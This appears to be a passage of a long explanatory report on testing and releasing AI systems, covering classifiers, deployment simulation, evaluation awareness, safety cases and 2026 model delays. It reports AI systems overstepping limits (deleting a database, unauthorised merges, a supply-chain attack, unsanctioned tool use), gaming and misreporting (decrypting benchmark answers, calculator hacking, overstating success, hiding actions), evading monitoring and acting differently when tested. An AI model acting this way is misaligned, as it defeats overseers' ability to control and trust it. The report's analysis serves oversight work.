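In both years, users' complaints led Anthropic to the problem. A model therefore needs a way for users to report bad answers, but this works only if somebody reads what the model produces. As a user quoted by InfoQ pointed out, a drop in quality is obvious to a person working alongside the model, but in an automated process it can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

### Limits on tools and permissions

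A system prompt can tell a model not to do something, but the model may do it anyway, as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite its instructions. Limiting a model's permissions is a stronger safeguard because ordinary software enforces the limits. If the assistant's account had no right to delete the database, the assistant could not have deleted it, even through a misunderstanding. The letter tool only needs to read letters and attach flags, so the hospital should not give it the right to delete letters, alter patient records or send messages.

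A system can still do too much of something it is permitted to do. Sculley and colleagues recommend "action limits", which alert a person when a system takes some action unusually often. At the hospital where 2% of letters are urgent, the tool should flag about 67 letters in every 1,000. If it flags 300 one morning, something has probably broken, and a limit of 150 would alert staff early. The limit has to be high enough that an ordinary busy day does not trigger it. A minimum would also make sense, because a tool that has flagged nothing by noon is more dangerous than one that flags too much.

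### Misuse classifiers

Permissions do little to stop a user who needs only text from the model to do something harmful. To catch such misuse, developers use a misuse classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and flags or blocks the harmful ones. The main difficulty is that harmful requests are very rare.

Suppose users send 100 million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A quick filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A slower, more careful check then reviews the flagged messages, keeping the flag on 98% of the harmful ones and clearing 99% of the harmless ones.

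| | Harmful | Harmless | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | |
| Flagged by the quick filter | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the careful check | 931 | about 1,000 | 48% |

More than 99 in 100 of the quick filter's alarms are false, even though the filter sounds excellent. Reviewing every alarm for one minute would take about 210 people working eight-hour days. The careful check reduces that to four people, but it misses 19 messages in addition to the 50 that the quick filter let through.

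The arrangement is also cheap, because the careful check runs on only about one message in a thousand. Even if it costs 100 times as much per message as the quick filter, it adds about 10% to the cost of filtering.

Anthropic's own classifiers developed in this direction. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased the computation needed for an answer by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) describes a two-stage replacement. A "probe" screens every exchange using the model's existing internal calculations, so it needs very little extra computation. Suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger classifier, which assesses the request and the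 answer together, and the system combines its score with the probe's. The extra computation fell to about 1%, and over a month of live use the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

The improvement in wrongful refusals is probably real, but its size is hard to state exactly because 0.38% of 5,000 conversations is only 19. Even a 0.05% rate would mean 50,000 wrongful refusals a day if users sent 100 million harmless messages daily. Missed harmful messages are harder to measure. A company can count refusals in live traffic, but it does not know how many harmful messages it missed, so it pays people to attack the system. In over 1,700 hours of such testing, Anthropic's testers found one serious weakness.

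### Where to set the filter

A stricter classifier catches more harmful requests but also blocks more innocent ones. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all questions about biology because it judged that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while the classifier improved. In August 2026, the company retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and in testing the new version intervened about 85% less often on biology. Professional work in fields such as virology and drug design remained blocked.

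Safeguards may intervene less often because the classifier is more accurate or because the policy has changed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (2026) reports about 60% fewer interventions per session by the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in software, which meant that some previously prohibited requests were now allowed.

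Safeguards also change what a benchmark measures. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and its less restricted twin, Claude Mythos 5.1, scored 60.9%. When Fable's safeguards intervened, a weaker model finished the task, so the lower score is the relevant one for a buyer of Fable.

Work on safety and security can also hold up a product altogether, as in the pause on general releases that Amodei announced.

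### Why layers help less when they fail together

The two-stage filter in the example blocks a message only if both stages flag it, so it reduces false alarms and slightly increases misses. To reduce misses, a developer needs separate safeguards, each of which can block a message on its own.

Suppose two such safeguards each miss 5% of harmful messages. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, so two or three of the 1,000 harmful messages will get through. If they miss exactly the same messages, 50 will get through, and the second safeguard will add only false alarms. The share that gets past both is the share the first misses multiplied by the share of *those* messages that the second also misses. The second safeguard's overall miss rate, which a supplier is likely to quote, can therefore be badly misleading.

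The same caution applies to false alarms. The careful check in the example clears 99% of them, which requires it to avoid repeating the quick filter's mistakes. If a developer trained both on similar examples and the check cleared only half, staff would still face about 50,000 false alarms a day.

So the layers should depend on different information. Anthropic found that its probe and its stronger classifier each detected things the other missed, presumably because the probe works from the model's internal calculations and the classifier from the text. Vetting customers before giving them access differs even more, since it doesn't involve reading the message at all. Sculley and colleagues warn that when models work in combination, improving one can make the whole system worse if its remaining errors coincide more closely with the others' errors.

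### Fallback and handover to people

Every system needs a plan for cases it cannot or should not handle. When a classifier blocks a request to one of the Fable models, the request usually goes to a less capable model instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. Businesses that build products on the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the usual success code with a stated reason for stopping. A program that checks only for error codes could easily treat the refusal as an answer.

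Users need to know when a fallback has happened. Otherwise, a customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether it came from a hidden limit or from a fault like those of 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic had to abandon hidden limits on what Fable 5 would do, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic had reasoned that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, but it conceded that this was the wrong tradeoff (quoted in Willison, 2026).

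Engineers also have to decide what a system does when one of its components stops working. It can "fail open", which means carrying on without the component, or "fail closed", which means stopping. Cloudflare now prefers to let traffic through if its bot detector fails, because its customers would rather have some bots than no website. A system that uses a classifier to catch misuse for biological weapons should presumably fail closed.

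The worst way for a system to fail is to produce what looks like an ordinary result. During Cloudflare's outage, an older version of its software kept running but gave every visit a score of zero, and customers who had chosen to block bots turned away large numbers of real people. Similarly, if the letter tool breaks and letters arrive without flags, staff may assume none are urgent. The screen should show that the letters are unsorted, and a clerk should then read them in the old way.

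### Records, versions and the off switch

A log of each letter, the tool's score and what staff did next lets the hospital work out why an urgent letter waited. The log also needs to record which versions of the model, prompt, settings, flagging threshold and data format were in use, because changing any of them can change the result. Sculley and colleagues observe that a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code. They recommend that engineers review configuration as carefully as code and be able to see at a glance how two versions of it differ.

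Keeping logs reduces privacy, as Anthropic's engineers discovered in 2025. The company is now introducing an arrangement in which business customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves.

Old versions are useful only if somebody can restore them quickly, but leaving unused code in place is hazardous. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

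Finally, someone has to be able to turn the system off and needs to have tried doing so. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after its first outage, Cloudflare had a second that affected 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. Engineers had used an off switch to disable a security rule. Cloudflare had never used the switch on that type of rule, and doing so exposed an error that had been in the code for years. The company also realised that its staff relied on its own products to reach the tools they would need in an emergency. It has since built backup access to 18 important services, and in April 2026 more than 200 employees practised using it.

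A hospital also needs practice at sorting letters without the tool. If the tool has sorted them for two years, the clerks who used to do it may have left, and switching it off would then leave 1,000 letters a day with nobody trained to read them.

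## How far can behaviour in use be predicted before release?

Anthropic's staff tested the 25-word limit in Claude Code for weeks and saw no harm, but a wider range of tests later showed some. A developer can always add more tests, but the chance of finding a failure depends on how closely the tests resemble real use and how rare the failure is.

### What each kind of test can show

| Test | Where the inputs come from | What the result shows |
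|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with known answers | Whether a model can do those tasks, and how it compares with other models |
| Adversarial testing | Experts who try to make the system misbehave | How much effort it takes to get past the safeguards |
| Shadow mode | Live cases at the place where the system will work | How often the system would have been right there |
| Replay | Past conversations with an earlier model | Roughly how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use |

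Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they become less reliable over time. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that the benchmark's answers have leaked into academic papers and blog posts, where a model may come across them while searching. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. That takes considerable skill, but BrowseComp was designed to measure how well a model searches for information.

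In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, experts try to make a model behave as badly as possible. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, search for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways round a model's safety rules. The government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable. These figures measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak. How often attacks succeed in use also depends on how many people try, and once a jailbreak is published, others can use it without repeating the work.

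Shadow mode gives a hospital figures for its own patients. Suppose the letter tool scores every letter for 30 days while staff, who can't see the scores, read all the letters as before. At 20 urgent letters a day, the hospital collects about 600, enough to estimate the share the tool catches to within two or three percentage points. The hospital also learns which urgent letters the tool would have missed, because staff have read every letter promptly. That is harder to find out after launch, when unflagged letters may wait to be read.

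The hospital can't learn in shadow mode how staff will respond to the flags. El Arab and colleagues found signs of clinicians trusting a tool too readily, and of tools adding to their work, and neither can happen while the scores are hidden. They also note that researchers increasingly recommend shadow mode but haven't settled exactly what it should involve.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has developed something similar for chatbots, which it calls deployment simulation. The company describes it in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and the full study is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

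1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the old model's answer.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a definition of each kind of bad behaviour, in the form of instructions to a grading model, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
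5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Because the sample is random, common uses of the chatbot are common in the test too, and nobody has to guess which uses will cause trouble.

Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers, API users and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts cover ordinary text chats in ChatGPT.

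For one release, GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which the team could not have fitted to the outcomes but which came too late to inform the release decision. The team also corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, and both corrections made its method look worse.

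### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error is 15 or about 7. Four of the results for GPT-5.4 show the range, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
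| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation gave good warning that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as its predecessor. It also predicted a large fall in the rate of fabricated facts, but the rate rose.

Williams and colleagues compared the method with a test OpenAI already used for launch decisions, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases and the difficult prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

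Simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one gave better predictions than the difficult prompts did. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but did not beat it on the overall measure the team had registered. One reason is that many of the rates hardly changed. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate for 8 of 11. This comparison favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those cases, and nobody knows before release which behaviours they will be. The simulation therefore seems more useful for warning of large changes than for improving the estimate of every rate.

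The same graders produce both the forecast and the measured outcome, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the graders are right. If they miss half of all lies, both figures fall by half and the forecast still appears accurate.

The method's best and worst results both involve calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. This was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT across these releases, and an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before launch. However, the team ran that audit after launch, so it shows only what the method could have found, and only for a single, fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

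To find the cause of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the live service. Most of the largest errors came from these differences. With a perfect copy of the live service, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was the software it used to run the model, which differed from the live version and which it has since fixed. This is easy to believe, given Anthropic's trouble with its own servers in 2025.

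Forecasts may also become less accurate over time. The team checked the forecasts for GPT-5.4 between one and three weeks after release. In earlier releases, a behaviour's rate often changed more from week to week under one model than from that model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI had altered the system prompt.

Outside researchers, who can't normally see a company's conversations, can get a rougher forecast from public ones. The team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free use of ChatGPT and agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. They were also right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a modest success, but the conversations were old and came from people using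 much weaker models.

### Agents that use tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and a stored conversation contains only what they returned to the old model. If the new model runs a different command, the result has to come from somewhere else. Running the command on a live system could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI uses another model to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 records of coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to an agent. They gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked these aids and 49.5% of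 the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A more capable judge might still see the difference. The original record is also less useful when the new model approaches the task very differently, which is presumably when new kinds of failure are most likely. As a further check, the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks and got rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not yet released, did worse in most categories.

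Misbehaviour in real coding sessions suggests that such forecasts are worth having. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Severe cases of agents evading monitoring appeared in about 2% of sessions, as did severe cases of agents overstating their success. Some agents merged code into the main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

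### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to recognise when it is being tested. It makes test results less reliable as predictions of behaviour in use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real situations.

Most tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of simulated ones and 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of conventional tests. It usually recognised the conventional tests by their format, for instance when a question read like an exam. "Metagaming", meaning reasoning about how overseers will judge an answer, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests.

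Newer models often seem to consider whether they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. The figure comes from AISI, whose summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The 96% figure does not measure how many results are wrong, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is.

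Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also mislead. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer who counted only the disclosures would have thought the model recognised tests less often than its predecessor.

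Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 90% of the test tasks, it will break the rule in 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29% of them. In real use, where it wrongly suspects a test 5% of the time, the rate will be about 1.9%, more than six times as high. Running more tests would measure the 0.29% more precisely but would not close the gap.

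There is evidence of this effect in real models. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added to it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. With one added line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

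Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this for all six models they compared in OpenAI's agent safety tests and in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and a false description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one. This may fit with the Fable 5.2 result, since the added line also described what the benchmark measured.

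In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

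So a developer needs to know how much awareness of a test changes each model's behaviour, and in which direction, but often doesn't. Anthropic judged in its audit of Mythos 5.2 that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for saying little about how those choices changed. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust its safety results up or down.

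Replay avoids most of the usual clues because everything before the new answer really happened. But the measurements of this come from GPT-5.2, and a newer model may detect small differences that GPT-5.2 did not.

### What a test with no failures proves

Even a perfectly realistic test leaves some risk open, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of messages. The chance that n independent messages contain no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

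(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, more than 95% of tests of that size would produce at least one failure.

After 200,000 messages without a failure, the bound is 3/200,000, or 1.5 in 100,000. For a service that handles 100 million messages a day, that allows up to 1,500 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million messages without a failure, which is three days of the service's entire traffic.

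The rule also shows how large a test has to be to find behaviour of a given rarity. Behaviour as common as the 2% Zhang measured would very probably turn up in 150 sessions. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including such a failure.

This bound holds only if the grader detects every failure. If it detects a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), so a grader that misses half raises the 1,500 to 3,000. New kinds of failure are even harder to detect, because the grader has no definition of them. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new misbehaviour, they assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new type only if the sample contained at least ten cases. They also allowed for up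 to ten new types. They found none, but on those assumptions the search could rule out only types more common than about 2.9 in 100,000, nearly seven times the bound from the rule of three.

Small groups are a problem for the hospital as well. If its month in shadow mode includes only four urgent handwritten letters and the tool catches all four, the tool could still be missing half of all such letters. The upper bound on its miss rate is 53%, calculated with the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/4), because 3/n is too rough for so few letters.

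### Which risks testing can bound

Testing works best for failures that are fairly common, recognisable to a grader, and found in kinds of use the developer has already seen. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in about 207 of every 100,000 answers. A replay of 1,500 messages would very probably have included at least one such lie, and a few hundred thousand are enough to estimate the rate reasonably well.

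For rarer failures, it helps to know which messages could cause them. Suppose a chatbot could give dangerous help with biology only in reply to a kind of message that makes up one in 10,000, and the developer can identify messages of that kind. If it tests 200,000 of them and finds no failure, the bound within that group is again 1.5 in 100,000. Only 10,000 such messages arrive each day, so the bound for the whole service is 0.15 failures a day, or about one a week. Williams and colleagues suggest a version of this for future simulations, in which evaluators oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. The bound doesn't cover dangerous answers to messages outside the group.

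Attackers look for the messages that work and repeat them, so a failure that testers saw once in a million randomly sampled messages can become common as soon as somebody publishes the prompt. Red-teaming can show that an attack is possible and roughly how hard it is, but it can't put an upper limit on how often people will succeed.

Replay also cannot cover uses that don't exist yet. People give a more capable model tasks they would never have given the old one, and a new tool lets it do things that no stored conversation contains. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capability. The rule of three fails here, as it does when a model behaves well only under test, because the trials don't resemble use, so running more of them doesn't help.

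How low the bound needs to be depends on the harm. A company might accept up to 1,500 needless requests for clarification a day, but the same number of useful answers to people building biological weapons would be a catastrophe.

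## Who decides that a system is ready, and on what grounds?

Before it sees the test results, a company should write down how many failures of each kind it will accept, such as 1,500 a day of one kind and none of another. By the time the results arrive, someone has usually promised customers a launch date, and a failure rate that looked too high a month earlier can start to look tolerable.

A release gate is a point that a system may not pass until it meets stated conditions. Before the month of shadow mode begins, the hospital might require the letter tool to catch at least 88% of urgent letters during that month. If the tool catches only 84%, the medical director can refuse to switch it on, even if the company is keen to start. Reviewers who can only advise may improve a product but can't block its release.

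Conditions set in advance rarely remove the need for judgement. In May 2025 Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts" to misuse a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy listed seven criteria for this. After going through the evidence in its report, the company still had to judge, in a separate section, whether the safeguards were sufficient overall.

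### A safety case for the letter tool

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers start with a claim, break it into smaller claims that together imply it, and give evidence for each. They should also name the assumptions most likely to be wrong, so that whoever decides whether to approve the system knows what to challenge.

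For the hospital where 2% of letters are urgent, the claim might be that staff will read every urgent letter within two working days. The argument would be that they read flagged letters the same day and all others within two days, and sort the post by hand if the tool breaks down.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flags about 90% of urgent letters | In shadow mode it caught 540 of 600 | Next year's letters will resemble last month's |
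| Staff read flagged letters the same day | A trial in one clinic; 67 letters at two minutes each take just over two hours | Staff will keep this up when nearly three flags in four are false |
| Staff read all other letters within two days | The hospital has the four clerks needed to read 933 letters a day | Managers will keep all four clerks |
| Staff sort by hand if the tool fails | A practice run every three months | Somebody will notice the failure |

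The claim does not depend much on the tool's accuracy, because staff read every letter within two days anyway. Its weakest point is that it relies on four clerks to read the 933 letters a day that the tool doesn't flag. Two of those letters are urgent, but because the other 99.8% are not, a manager looking for savings may want to cut the clerks' jobs. If the hospital does this and the unread pile grows to ten working days' post, it will contain about 20 urgent letters at any time. No test of the model would reveal this risk, so the hospital should keep the tool switched on only while the unread pile stays below a set size.

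Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar layout on a much larger scale. Its part on misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, sets out eight numbered claims, a core argument and a list of limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is an odd choice of reviewer because the report is about how far people can trust Claude.

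One of the eight claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Four other claims support this one, but each concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Similarly, combining safeguards adds little protection if they all miss the same messages.

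### Scoring readiness

In July 2026 Bousetouane proposed a way of turning the decision into a number. The ProofAgent Index gives an AI agent a score out of 100 for each of four things: its behaviour in tests, the quality of its working context (instructions, tools and guardrails), the evidence that it complies with the relevant rules, and its governance, which includes who owns it, who monitors it and whether anyone can roll it back. With equal weights, the overall score is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together:

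(E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

A low score on one part lowers the index more than it would lower an ordinary average. An agent with 99 on three parts and 20 on governance would average 79, but its index is 66, still just above the paper's threshold of 65 for release with caveats. Bousetouane therefore adds "hard blocks", such as a critical safety failure or missing compliance evidence, which cap the index at 64 regardless of the other scores.

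The paper's main argument is that capability alone does not make an agent ready, and its experiments give that some support. Bousetouane tested three Llama models of different strengths on healthcare and finance tasks, each with a poor working context and a good one. Across 10,000 turns designed to provoke failures, the strongest model failed 49% of the time in the poor context and 0.8% in the good one. The middle model did about as well as the strongest in both, but the weakest still failed 52% of the time in the good context. Improving the context therefore helped the middle model far more than replacing it with the strongest would have, but it was not enough to make the weakest model reliable.

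There is much less evidence for the index itself. Bousetouane scored 12 set-ups and gave each a separate exam, which four passed. When each set-up that passed was paired with each one that failed, the one that passed had the higher index in 98% of pairs, counting a tie as half. The paper reports 80% for the behaviour score alone and gives the difference as a reason to use the full index. But in its own table of results, the four set-ups that passed scored at least 96 for behaviour and none of the others scored above 53, so the figure for the behaviour score alone should be 100%. Bousetouane also works for ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the index.

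Behavioural tests can't cover governance, which is the better reason to ask about it. For example, an agent can pass every test even if nobody at the hospital using it has the authority to switch it off.

### What the laboratories have promised

The largest AI companies describe how they decide whether to proceed in published safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they consider most dangerous and how they will respond to them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

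Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July. It covers four kinds of capability:

- helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- acting with enough independence and access to sabotage important work
- automating AI research, or greatly speeding it up

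For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it thinks every leading developer should do. The industry-wide standard is a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to meeting that standard on its own, because if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors. The other is when all the competitors with such models have strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. Applying either rule requires good information about other companies, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. The company also keeps the right to pause whenever it sees fit.

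OpenAI makes a similar allowance for competition, which it added when it updated its framework, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). The latest version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year, and a companion document from May 2026 explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and Europe. One critic argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework falls short of a real commitment because its sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

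A model that reaches a danger level in one of these frameworks can still be released if its safeguards are good enough for the capability. OpenAI makes that judgement itself. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking skills in a forthcoming model called Astra. It launched GPT-6 Astra the following month.

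### Models held back in 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, draws on the Wall Street Journal to report that, in testing, the model used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking, and tried to hide what it had or had not done.

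The fault seems to have come partly from an improvement in the model, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. Jain explained that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). An agent that keeps trying will finish more work, but it will also carry on when it should stop to ask.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is a practical release test because nobody has to agree on what counts as safe in absolute terms. However, a model exactly as deceptive as the one already on sale would pass. Reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or cancelled it. Customers did not wait long for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was available by mid-November.

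Anthropic's delays affected more stages. In the summer, after Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests, it paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, which made the criteria a true gate, though on people's work instead of a product.

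In November Amodei said Anthropic had paused general releases because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one of its most advanced models while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

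Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports a six-week delay to a model's release. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and forecasters who studied the announcement describe a delay to training. The pause on releases has no fixed end, and Amodei said the six-week delay could also last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

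The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. The forecasters estimate that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress they expect. All these figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could be very valuable even if it didn't delay those capabilities, depending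 on what Anthropic's engineers get done in that time.

### Companies as judges of their own work

All these refusals were the companies' own decisions, and another chief executive might have decided differently. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, usually hear of it afterwards. They must approve it in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

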